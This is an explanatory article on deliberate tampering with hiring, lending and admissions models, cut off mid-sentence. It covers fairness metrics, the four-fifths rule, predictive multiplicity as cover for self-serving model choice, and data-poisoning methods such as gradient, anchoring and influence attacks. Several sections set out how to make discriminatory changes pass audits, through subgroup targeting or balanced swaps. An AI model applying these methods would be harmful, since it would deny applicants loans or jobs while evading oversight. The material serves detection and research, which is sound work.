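# Tampering with decision algorithms in hiring, lending and admissions: how unfair results can be made to look like chance, and how to detect it

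## What would count as tampering with a hiring, lending or admissions algorithm?

Banks, employers and universities often use statistical models to help sort the people who apply to them. A decision model turns a person's record into a score, and a threshold or a human being turns the score into a decision. Tampering is a deliberate change to the data, training, parameters or selection of such a model, which someone makes in order to alter who gets the loan, the job or the place. (Parameters are the numbers inside a trained model that fix how much each fact about a person counts.)

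Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) observed in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* that most methods in research on unfair models assume a benevolent developer who is trying to remove discrimination from the model. Without that assumption, establishing intent becomes a recurring difficulty. A model can be unfair for many innocent reasons, so an unfair result alone does not show that anybody wanted it.

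### From record to decision

When someone applies for a car loan, the lender assembles a record of their income, existing debts, years in the current job and late payments, and a model converts that record into one number. In the United States, that number is often a FICO score, a proprietary credit score that runs from 300 to 850. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give 620 as a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, which corresponds to 82 percent of borrowers not defaulting. With that cutoff, an applicant who scores 634 is approved and never learns how close the decision was. If the model had scored the same record 15 points lower, at 619, the lender would have refused the loan. Someone who wants to change decisions can therefore do so with small shifts near the cutoff, without making strong applicants look hopeless.

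Résumé screening follows the same chain. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements the city's law on automated hiring tools, gives the example of an employer that uses a tool to screen résumés and schedule interviews. The record is a résumé, the score may be a ranking, a tag or a recommendation, and the decision is whether the person gets an interview. The employer needs a bias audit even though people make the final choice later. But the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It doesn't cover a score that a recruiter weighs equally with a reference and a writing sample.

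University admissions often work in that looser way. A model may predict first-year grades from a transcript and test results, and an admissions officer then reads the whole file alongside the prediction. There may be no fixed threshold. A tampered score affects the decision only as much as it sways the officer, though it can also determine which files get a careful reading.

### Who handles the model

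To build a model, a lender gathers records of old loans and their outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions closely fit those outcomes. The lender holds back some of the records for testing. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) used 80 percent of each of its datasets, including a public file of German credit records, for training and the other 20 percent for testing. If the model predicts well on records it has not seen, the lender puts it to use (deployment) and from time to time retrains it on newer cases (updating). But if the training and test records come from the same corrupted source, the model can score well by reproducing the corruption.

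Many people are involved in this process. Credit bureaus and data brokers supply records, and contractors may label them. A vendor may build the model and sell it to hundreds of clients, or a firm may send its data to an outside trainer and get a finished model back. The firm's staff usually set the threshold and decide when to update the model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has separate parts on development and use, validation and monitoring, governance, and products from vendors and other third parties. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current version in April 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026).

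A single company can also handle both the model and the evidence about it. In New York's résumé example, the vendor collects past selection data from several employers and gives it to the auditor. The rule bars the auditor from having worked on the tool or holding a financial interest in its vendor, but the auditor still works from the vendor's figures. Employers remain legally exposed even when they buy the tool from a vendor. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns that plaintiffs will generally sue the employer that used it.

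### Tampering, inherited bias, error and drift

A lending model can refuse many women who would have repaid even if nobody has tampered with it. It may have learned to do so from old loan files, compiled when loan officers held women to a stricter standard. Daily Report describes similar inherited bias in hiring, where systems that learn from past employment data may replicate or even amplify the disparities in that data.

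Mistakes can have the same effect. Solans and colleagues mention annotators who systematically mislabel pictures of people with a certain skin color, and a programmer who reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet could do as much damage. Drift can have this effect without anyone making a mistake, because the world changes after the model is trained. A model that learned to treat three employers in two years as a warning sign will misjudge people once short contracts become normal in their trade, some groups more than others.

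Tampering is distinguished by its purpose, which cannot be determined from a model's parameters, so some cases are hard to classify. Yeung (2018), in *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, imagined attackers who keep training models on data they know to be biased, without altering any records. This seems to be tampering if they chose the data to get the biased result, but from outside it looks exactly like carelessness. A bank that openly adjusts its model so that fewer creditworthy women are refused loans has also deliberately changed who gets a loan. Few people would call that tampering, because the bank has authorized and recorded the change and can be asked to defend it. Concealment is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by tampering.

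### Points of access

The training data are the most exposed point because so many outsiders contribute to them. Solans and colleagues give two examples of how they could be corrupted. The developer of a tool for predicting reoffending could sample the data in a discriminatory way, or a minority of ill-intentioned people could answer an online survey that is later used to train a model. Data poisoning means adding or changing training records so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In their experiments, it worked even when the attacker had neither the model nor its training set, only other data of the same kind.

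Whoever runs the training process can tamper more subtly, by choosing what the model should predict, which records to leave out, and how much a mistake about one group counts relative to a mistake about another. A client who gets the finished model from an outside trainer sees none of these choices.

Someone with write access to a trained model can tamper with it by editing its parameters directly. This leaves the training data unchanged, so a review of the data alone would not detect it.

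Choosing between models is the least conspicuous way to tamper, since it involves no forged record or edited number. Equally accurate models can give the same person different decisions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. An operator can therefore train many legitimate models and keep the one that gives the decision they want, a practice called self-serving model choice. Under US guidelines published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), an employer with two substantially equally valid selection procedures should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. An operator with the opposite aim could search the same procedures for the one with the greatest adverse impact.

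The last possible target is the input the model receives at decision time. A clerk who raises an applicant's income in the file commits ordinary fraud but does not change the model. Inputs are part of tampering when someone has already given the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a secret trigger in the record.

### Motives

In an October 2018 article on Scientific American's blog network, Yeung, a behavioral scientist at the RAND Corporation, gave one of the early public warnings that people might plant bias on purpose. A company could release biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it and spoil their own products. Hate groups or political advocates could use a biased algorithm to exclude people by race, gender or religion, or to justify doing so. Foreign actors could try to undermine a government's legitimacy. A firm could also mask its own discriminatory lending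 or hiring, a danger Yeung took from a US government study on big data and privacy.

Two years later Mehrabi and colleagues added two motives. An adversary might make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it, or might bias credit decisions for profit. One can also add a personal grudge, where an insider wants one particular person refused.

These motives lead to different kinds of tampering, which matters for detection. Somebody who wants to discredit an institution needs the unfairness to be noticed, so the disparity should be large and easy to measure. Somebody who sells approvals needs to change only a handful of decisions and wants the overall figures to stay the same. An operator who hides discrimination behind a machine has lawful access to every stage, knows which figures the regulator checks, and wants those figures to pass. Yeung thought such attacks were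 insidious because accidental bias is so common that deliberate bias can plausibly be passed off as accidental. The article was a warning and reported no actual attack. The two 2020 papers provided stronger evidence by showing that models trained on synthetic and public data could be tampered with, but this shows only that such attacks are feasible.

### Measuring unfairness

All of this requires a way to measure how unfair a model is. There are several measures, and they can give conflicting results. For example, suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and we know which of them are qualified, meaning they would repay. Somebody then replaces the lender's original model with an altered one.

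| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Approvals, original model | 48 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Approvals, altered model | 51 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favorable decision. The original model approves 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 people in group A and 24 + 14 = 38 of the 100 in group B, so the rates are 56 and 38 percent. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 38/56 = 0.68. A ratio below 0.8 fails the US four-fifths rule. The statistical parity difference is the higher rate minus the lower, here 18 percentage points.

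None of these figures takes account of who would repay. The equal opportunity difference does: it is the gap between the groups' selection rates among qualified people only. If Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval and Y = 1 for a person who would repay, it is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = 1)|.

For the original model, this gap is 48/60 − 24/30, or 80 percent minus 80 percent, which is zero. The equalized odds difference is the larger of this gap and the same gap among unqualified people, those with Y = 0. The original model approves 8 of 40 defaulters in group A and 14 of 70 in group B, 20 percent each, so the equalized odds difference is also zero.

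| Measure | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 56% and 38% | 52% and 42% |
| Impact ratio | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Statistical parity difference | 18 points | 10 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 points | 15 points |
| Equalized odds difference | 0 points | 27.5 points |

The original model fails the four-fifths rule, although it gives equally qualified people in the two groups the same chance of approval. The altered model passes the rule, but in group B it approves three fewer people who would repay and seven more who will default, and a loan they can't repay doesn't help them. In group A it approves three more people who would repay and seven fewer who will default. Both models approve 94 people and are right 80 percent of the time, so a manager who watched only accuracy and the impact ratio would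 record the swap as an improvement.

The contradiction arises because the groups differ in the share of people who would repay, and it also appears in real data. When Hardt and colleagues applied each criterion to the FICO scores, the cutoffs and profits differed. With the required non-default rate set at 82 percent, a single race-blind cutoff earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent, and equal selection rates 69.8 percent. A lender may have honest reasons for preferring any of these, so the preference is not a sign of tampering. But a tamperer who knows which criterion the lender uses can work out which disparities are going unchecked.

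The toy table shows who is qualified, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The two measures that depend on qualification are therefore much harder to compute in practice than the ones that only count decisions. New York's rule requires at least the measures that count decisions, namely selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The altered model looks better than the original on the required figures.

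### The four-fifths rule and its standing

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps may still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. In the table above, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the original model's 18 points about one time in 90, and a gap as wide as the altered model's 10 points about one time in six.

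Any such rule is less reliable for small groups, where one person can change the result. In one line of New York's worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. The city lets an auditor leave any category below 2 percent of the data, including this one, out of the ratio if the auditor justifies the omission and publishes the counts. Under the federal guidelines, if a whole hiring process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually will not examine its individual steps, so a tampered résumé screen could go unexamined if later interviews even out the totals.

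Federal agencies may soon stop using the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, because they provide for liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's intent, though it noted that they were still in effect. The EEOC has since sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit discrimination rule, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Employers can still be liable for unequal effects under Title VII itself. Lenders can still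 be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* reminds creditors.

The change affects some kinds of tampering more than others. An employer who rigs a model against a protected group (people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination) discriminates intentionally, and all sides of this dispute agree that this is still unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts unequal results as evidence that can "smoke out" hidden intent. Sabotage by an outsider is a harder case, because the employer did not intend to discriminate, and the rejected applicants would probably have to rely on the theory of unequal effects that the federal agencies are giving up.

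## Why can deliberate unfairness look like chance?

The two lending models in the example above were each right about 160 of 200 people, yet they gave different answers about at least 20 of them. A lender can get such a pair without tampering, by training the same kind of model twice on the same loan files and changing only the random numbers that the training starts from. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) formally defines this kind of disagreement between similarly accurate models, which it calls predictive multiplicity, and proposes ways to measure it. Some applicants' results are therefore arbitrary before anyone interferes. A lender that wants to refuse one of these applicants can choose the model that does so and truthfully say that it is as accurate as the other.

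Many different rules fit a lender's records about equally well, because a loan file leaves out most of what determines whether somebody repays and a training algorithm has only a limited number of files to learn from. Developers arrive at one rule through a long series of choices. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and sort these choices by the reason behind them. A developer may add a fairness constraint on purpose, keep a popular default setting out of habit, and pick the random seed (the number that fixes the random steps in training) for no reason at all. They add that few real choices belong wholly to one category. This makes it hard to infer a motive from a development log. A seed looks the same in the log whether somebody picked it blindly or because of which applicants the resulting rule rejects.

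### Measuring the disagreement

Marx and colleagues start from the most accurate model they can find and consider every model of the same type whose error rate is at most, say, one percentage point higher. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set would reverse the original model's decision. Discrepancy is the largest share of the original model's decisions that any single model in the set would reverse.

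Their toy example shows how much the models can differ. Adapted to loans, it has 100 applicants and two yes-or-no facts about each. Each row of the table represents 25 applicants.

| Fact 1, fact 2 | True outcome | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | Default | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| No, yes | Repay | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Yes, no | Repay | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
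| Yes, yes | Default | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is wrong about one row, so each is 75 percent accurate, and no model that only adds up points for the two facts can do better. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. The ambiguity is 100 percent, because every applicant would get a different answer from at least one of the four.

Accuracy limits this effect. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the two of them make mistakes. If R is the error rate of the best model and ε is the extra error that the set allows, then

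discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε.

The two lending models in the toy example reach this limit. Each has an error rate of 20 percent, so they can disagree about at most 40 percent of applicants, or 80 people out of 200. More accurate models can disagree about fewer applicants, which limits how much anyone can exploit the disagreement.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure something more ordinary, which they call self-consistency: the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person when each learned from a different sample of the data. To estimate it, they draw many new training sets at random from the original one, repeating some records and leaving out others, and train a model on each. If B models split into B₀ refusals and B₁ approvals for one applicant, then

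self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, a unanimous decision scores 1, a split of 81 to 20 scores 0.68, and a split of 51 to 50 scores just under 0.5, about what a coin toss would give.

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe the most extreme results someone could get by searching through good models, so they indicate how much room a tamperer has. Self-consistency describes what happens when a developer retrains without seeking a particular result. An investigator who wants to know whether chance could explain a refusal needs to use self-consistency, because almost any refusal near the threshold will seem explainable by chance when compared with the most extreme model in the set.

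### How large the ordinary noise is

Much of the evidence comes from predicting whether people will reoffend, because ProPublica published a large file of records on COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. In 2020 Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1 percent less accurate than the best one reversed the predictions for over 17 percent of the people in that file, and that the choice of model affected the predictions for 44 percent.

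Cooper and colleagues later trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on the same records and repeated this with ten different splits into training and test data. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the prediction was close to a coin toss. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups stayed fairly small, so an audit of those gaps alone would have found little wrong. In an older census dataset that researchers use to predict income, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less stable for men than for women.

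Their wider study found that most of the standard datasets for fairness research come close to fair once one accounts for this variation. A gap between groups in one trained model may therefore disappear when the developer retrains it. An operator could use this to blame a deliberate gap on the random seed, and an accuser who has seen only one model would struggle to refute it.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical predictions, cites a finding that two independently trained models disagree about as often as either is wrong. By that rule of thumb, two untampered lending models, each wrong 20 percent of the time, would disagree about some 40 of 200 applicants, half the theoretical maximum. Models differ more often on fine-grained scores than on yes-or-no decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and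 colleagues built two similarly accurate university admissions models that put over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the score range.

Routine data cleaning also changes the amount of noise. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) predicted incomes from records with missing values. Changing the method of filling in those values moved the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14 to 24 percent. Few reviewers would think to ask who chose the method or why.

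*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement in its study of RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo wrote an algorithm that applies the legal definition of reoffending, used it to label about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, and trained simple models that add up whole-number points for facts about each person. They collected 78 models from ten random starting points, all with similar accuracy and similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. They compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people who left prison in 2019 and whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024.

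Two models drawn at random from the 78 agreed about a person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. Singh and Castillo also proved how low the agreement could have been. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements across all people is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible among them. Their basic scoring models were wrong about roughly 35 percent of the test group. At that error rate, the average agreement among 78 models could fall to about 54 percent. The actual agreement was far higher because the models mostly made their mistakes about the same people.

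The points the models gave for the same fact varied widely, so they were not near-copies of each other. They disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their stricter requirements may have helped the models agree. Earlier studies had asked only for accuracy, but here a worse record could never lower a person's risk score, and every model had to keep the group gaps small. If they are right, a lender could impose similar rules on its models to reduce the noise, and with it the cover for tampering. But the study covers only one prison system and one simple type of model. Even when all 78 models agree about a person, somebody who searched for a model that would reverse that person's result might still find one. Singh and Castillo leave that question open.

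A single product can also give the same CV different scores. *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, reports a test the group ran on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February of that year. According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and one staff member per role applied to every listing with the same CV. They also sent ten copies of each CV to a single listing. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the testers had set the software to reject scores below 6, invite scores from 6 to 9 to an interview, and put higher scores in the pile for offers. The scores there varied enough to change a rejection into an interview.

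Talenteria (2026) acknowledged in its reply that scores may vary, and noted that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. The trial version used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, which the company has since replaced with GPT-5 models. Language models often answer the same request in different ways, which may account for the scores, though the testers did not establish the cause. The test used two applicants and free trial accounts, so it shows that such noise exists but not how often real applicants lose interviews because of it. Because of this noise, getting an interview after resubmitting a rejected CV does not prove that anyone cheated. Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month, so an investigator in the autumn may be unable to reproduce a score from the spring.

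### Whom the harm falls on

Noise on this scale hides some kinds of tampering better than others. Harm to a whole protected group is the easiest to find, because every affected applicant adds to the same total. Even so, it can take more applicants than many employers ever see. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and somebody alters it so that group B's rate falls. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the gap, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. With p₁ and p₂ for the two approval rates, the auditor needs about

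n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

applicants from each group.

| Group B's approval rate after tampering | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group | Approvals lost in group B by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.95 | about 4,230 | about 127 |
| 50% | 0.83 | about 385 | about 38 |

Both versions pass the four-fifths rule. Under the milder one, more than three times as many people lose their approval before the auditor can expect to notice it. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed to detect it, and so doubles the number of people harmed before detection. An employer with 500 applicants a year from each group would need more than eight years to reach 4,230, and would probably have replaced the model long before then.

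A tamperer can also target a small subgroup. Suppose group B has 1,000 applicants, and 20 of them are women over 55 from one district. If the altered model approves 6 of these women instead of 12, group B's overall approval rate falls only from 60 to 59.4 percent. An auditor who already suspected that these women were treated unfairly would have good evidence, since chance alone would produce six or fewer approvals only about one time in 150. An auditor with no such suspicion would have to check every subgroup. Two sexes, seven racial categories, five age bands and five districts make 350 subgroups, and if each had 20 members, about two of them would have six or fewer approvals by chance. New York's audit covers only sex and race, so it would not check subgroups defined by age or district.

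Tampering that targets a few individuals barely changes the group rates, so an investigator has to look at how each person would have fared under other good models. In the Catalan study, about 30 percent of people got a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models. Refusing one of these people looks ordinary, and an operator can arrange it through self-serving model choice. It is much more suspicious to refuse someone whom every retrained model approves. Applicants near the threshold are therefore easier to harm unnoticed than strong applicants.

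Some tampering follows no visible pattern. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have 600 approvals, and in each group somebody turns 30 approvals into refusals and 30 refusals into approvals. They may have sold 60 approvals and refused 60 other people to keep the totals the same. Both selection rates stay at 60 percent, so the impact ratio is still 1 and the statistical parity difference is still zero. Yet 120 people get a different decision from the one the original model would have given them.

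The more demanding measures may not change either. Accuracy, the equal opportunity difference and the equalized odds difference all stay the same if, in each group, the newly approved people include as many who would repay as the newly refused people do. That condition is plausible near the threshold, where applicants resemble each other. The altered model disagrees with the original on 6 percent of applicants, while two randomly chosen models in Singh and Castillo's study disagreed on 9 percent, so an innocent switch from one good model to another could easily have changed more decisions than this fraud did.

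### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

The 60 people who lost their approvals in that example have an obvious complaint, because somebody cheated them. It is less clear whether they would have a complaint if an honest retraining had produced the same changes.

Scarcity forces every decision-maker to make arbitrary choices. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that an employer with 10 jobs and 25 qualified applicants has over 3.2 million ways to fill the jobs with qualified people. Fifteen qualified applicants must be rejected whomever the employer chooses. Jain and colleagues also dispute the word "arbitrary". They adopt Creel and Hellman's definition, under which a model is arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes. An accurate model does serve them, so picking it over an equally accurate rival is not arbitrary in this sense.

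Creel and Hellman accept that relying on a single model may be unfair for other reasons. If every employer in an industry uses the same model, an applicant whom it ranks low will be refused everywhere. They see this repetition as the problem with arbitrary decisions, so they suggest that decision-makers choose at random among the equally good models.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi argue that a developer choosing a seed can be much like a judge tossing a coin to decide a case, a comparison they take from earlier work. In their account, how much this matters depends on whether the person has other equivalent chances. A job seeker applies to many firms, and some randomness keeps one model from rejecting them everywhere. A defendant or a patient often gets only one decision. Lending and admissions can resemble either case. A borrower in a city with a dozen banks has other chances, but a student who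 can afford only the local university does not.

*Data as a Lever* summarizes a 2025 argument by Gur-Arieh and Lee, who draw the line slightly differently. They prefer consistency when the question has a factual answer or a single body decides, and diversity when the question is about values or there are many decision-makers. It is unclear which they would prefer for loans, because whether somebody will repay is a factual question, but many banks make the decision.

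Noise can harm even applicants who have other chances. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) point out that job seekers whose results vary from model to model cannot learn from past applications which ones deserve more effort. If they improve their records to satisfy one model, an update may make that work worthless. The researchers argue that under Canadian anti-discrimination law, subjecting a protected group to more arbitrariness could count as adverse impact. They find a lack of legal arguments against arbitrariness itself, which leaves little legal argument to make for people whom noise harms regardless of group.

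Singh and Castillo propose settling doubtful cases in the inmate's favor, by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. In their test, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as risks from 43 percent, under the basic scoring models, to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders whom the models missed from 17 to 31 percent. They defend the policy for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person assessed. An employer with 10 jobs cannot settle 25 doubtful cases in the applicants' favor, and a bank that settled doubtful cases this way would make more loans that people can't repay.

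Choosing at random among good models is defensible, much as a lottery is, because nobody controls who loses. That justification no longer applies when an operator trains a hundred models and keeps the one that rejects a personal enemy, even though the model is as accurate as the other 99. Creel and Hellman's definition does not rule out this model, because it still serves the operator's purposes, so the objection has to be to how the operator chose it.

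## How does poisoned training data make a model unfair?

An operator who trains a hundred models and keeps one needs control of the whole training process. Someone who can only secretly add records to the training data has much less control, but the lender can still produce an unfair model by training on those records.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 old loan records, including 40 for middle-income women, of whom 24 (60 percent) repaid. The lender's simple model sorts people by sex and income band and approves a category if at least half of its members repaid, so it approves middle-income women. Somebody then adds ten false records of middle-income women who defaulted. The file now has 24 repayments among 50 such women, or 48 percent, so the retrained model refuses middle-income women.

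Overall accuracy hardly changes. The original model approved these 40 women and was wrong about the 16 who didn't repay. The poisoned model refuses them and is wrong about the 24 who did, so it makes eight more mistakes on the 1,000 genuine records, and accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. A lender that tests the model on the poisoned file would even see an improvement, since refusing these women is correct for 26 of the group's 50 records and approving them is correct for only 24. The impact ratio may look acceptable too. If half the 1,000 people are women and the original model approved 60 percent of each sex, the women's selection rate falls to 52 percent and the ratio to 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule.

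The same arithmetic works for any category. If it has n members and a share p of them repaid, the model changes its answer once the number of false defaults exceeds

(2p − 1) × n.

For the 40 women, the expression equals 8, so nine false records would have been enough. It also gives the number of correct decisions that the lender loses. If 90 percent of the women had repaid, the attacker would have needed 33 false records, and the lender would have lost 3.2 points of accuracy. The categories that take the fewest false records to attack are therefore also the ones where the damage is hardest to see. An attacker who can alter existing records needs only about half as many changes. Turning five of the 24 repayments into defaults leaves 19 repayments out of 40, or 47.5 percent.

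In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. If a training algorithm treats everyone in a subgroup alike and minimizes its mistakes, then flipping more than half of the subgroup's labels (the recorded outcomes) forces it to give the whole subgroup the wrong answer. Real models only partly behave this way. A decision tree can single out middle-income women, but a basic logistic regression, which adds up points for each fact about a person, can only lower the scores of all women or of everyone with a middle income, so poisoning it also affects many other people.

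### Two problems, one inside the other

With a more complicated model, nobody can work out by hand which false records will do the most harm. Researchers write the attacker's task as one optimization problem wrapped around another:

maximize U(θ; V) over P, where θ minimizes L(θ; D ∪ P) and |P| = ε|D|.

D is the set of clean training records and P the set of poisoned ones. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the lender picks the parameters θ that minimize the loss L, a measure of how badly the model fits its training records. In the outer problem, the attacker picks P to maximize the resulting model's unfairness U on a separate set of clean records, V. The poisoning budget ε, which was 1 percent in the example, limits how many records the attacker may add.

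The attacker never touches the parameters, and the lender trains the model honestly. The attacker can therefore only find out what a set of false records does by training a model on it, which makes the search slow. The methods below reduce the number of sets they have to try in different ways.

### Following the slope

The method that Solans and colleagues published in 2020 optimizes one false record at a time. It starts with a genuine record, flips its label, and calculates how a slight change in each of the record's values would alter the trained parameters and therefore the model's unfairness. It then moves the values a small step in the direction that increases unfairness most, retrains the model, and repeats the process until unfairness stops increasing. The values must stay within the range found in the real data. The calculation is possible because, at the end of training, no small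 change in the parameters would lower the loss, and calculus shows how the parameters must move to keep this true when one record changes. The method requires a model whose parameters respond smoothly to the data, which rules out decision trees.

An impact ratio is a poor guide for such a search. It jumps when somebody crosses the threshold and stays flat otherwise, so most small steps appear to do nothing. Solans and colleagues replace it with a smooth, group-weighted loss:

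U = Σ ℓ(x, approve) over the disadvantaged group + λ Σ ℓ(x, refuse) over the advantaged group.

Here ℓ(x, y) is the model's loss on person x if y were the right answer. The formula treats approval as the right answer for everyone in the disadvantaged group and refusal as the right answer for everyone in the advantaged group. An attacker who makes this loss as large as possible pushes the model to refuse the disadvantaged group and approve the advantaged one. The weight λ is the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the advantaged one, which stops the larger group from dominating the sum.

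The first tests of the attack used ten artificial datasets of 2,000 people each, in which the groups differed by increasing amounts. Disparities rose in all ten, and rose most where the groups were already furthest apart. Much of the added unfairness came from the poisoned models giving favorable results to many more unqualified members of the advantaged group. The models wrongly turned away slightly fewer qualified members of the disadvantaged group than before the poisoning, so an investigator who looked only for wrongly refused people would have missed this unfairness.

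On the COMPAS records of 6,167 people, the attack caused more undeserved good results in one group and more undeserved bad results in the other. Solans and colleagues also ran a standard poisoning attack that aims only to make a model inaccurate. It affected fairness far less, so the disparity was not just a side effect of reduced accuracy.

### Anchors and influence

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two attacks a few months later, the simpler of which is the anchoring attack. For example, it picks a woman who repaid a loan and surrounds her record with false records of similar women who defaulted, then places false repayments around the record of a man who defaulted. This shifts the model's boundary between approvals and refusals, so the model wrongly classifies other people with similar records. In the experiments, the false records were exact copies of the target with the opposite label.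 One version of the attack picks targets at random, and another picks the people with the most neighbors of the same group and outcome. Both versions are fast because they don't need calculus.

The influence attack uses a gradient, as Solans and colleagues do, but with a different measure of unfairness:

U = accuracy loss + λ × (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ).

The code zᵢ records which group person i belongs to, z̄ is the average of these codes, and the score d(xᵢ) is how far the person's record lies on the approval side of the boundary. The sum is the covariance between group and score, which is large when one group tends to score high and the other low. The attack starts with one favorable record from the advantaged group and one unfavorable record from the disadvantaged group, makes many copies of both, and moves the copies in whichever direction raises U, within limits that an outlier filter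 would accept. The attack mostly damages accuracy when the weight λ is low and mostly damages fairness when it is higher.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on German credit records, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, adding poisoned data equal to 10 to 100 percent of the clean data. The influence attack raised the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference the most, and the anchoring attack outperformed an attack using the loss function of Solans and colleagues in most cases. However, the formula Mehrabi and colleagues published tunes the influence attack on the same test set used to measure the result. A real attacker would seldom have the cases a lender will use to test the model.

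Three teams tried to reproduce this work, with mixed success. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not do it from the paper alone and found it difficult even with the original code. After filling the gaps with their own assumptions, they supported three of its five main claims. They also found that how well the attacks worked depended on the rule for stopping the search. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a study with the same title, confirmed most of the claims, including that both attacks affect fairness and that λ controls how much performance is lost. By reversing the sign of λ, they also used the influence attack to make a model fairer. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) published *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*; the journal ReScience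 C uses the prefix "[¬Re]" for failed replications. The basic effect seems real, but the exact effect sizes in the original paper deserve less trust.

### Sorting people by group alone

The most unfair model possible approves everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, prove that enough poison will always turn one simple kind of model into this. The model is naive Bayes, which considers each possible outcome Y and multiplies how common that outcome is by how common the person's group S and each of their other traits X are among people with that outcome:

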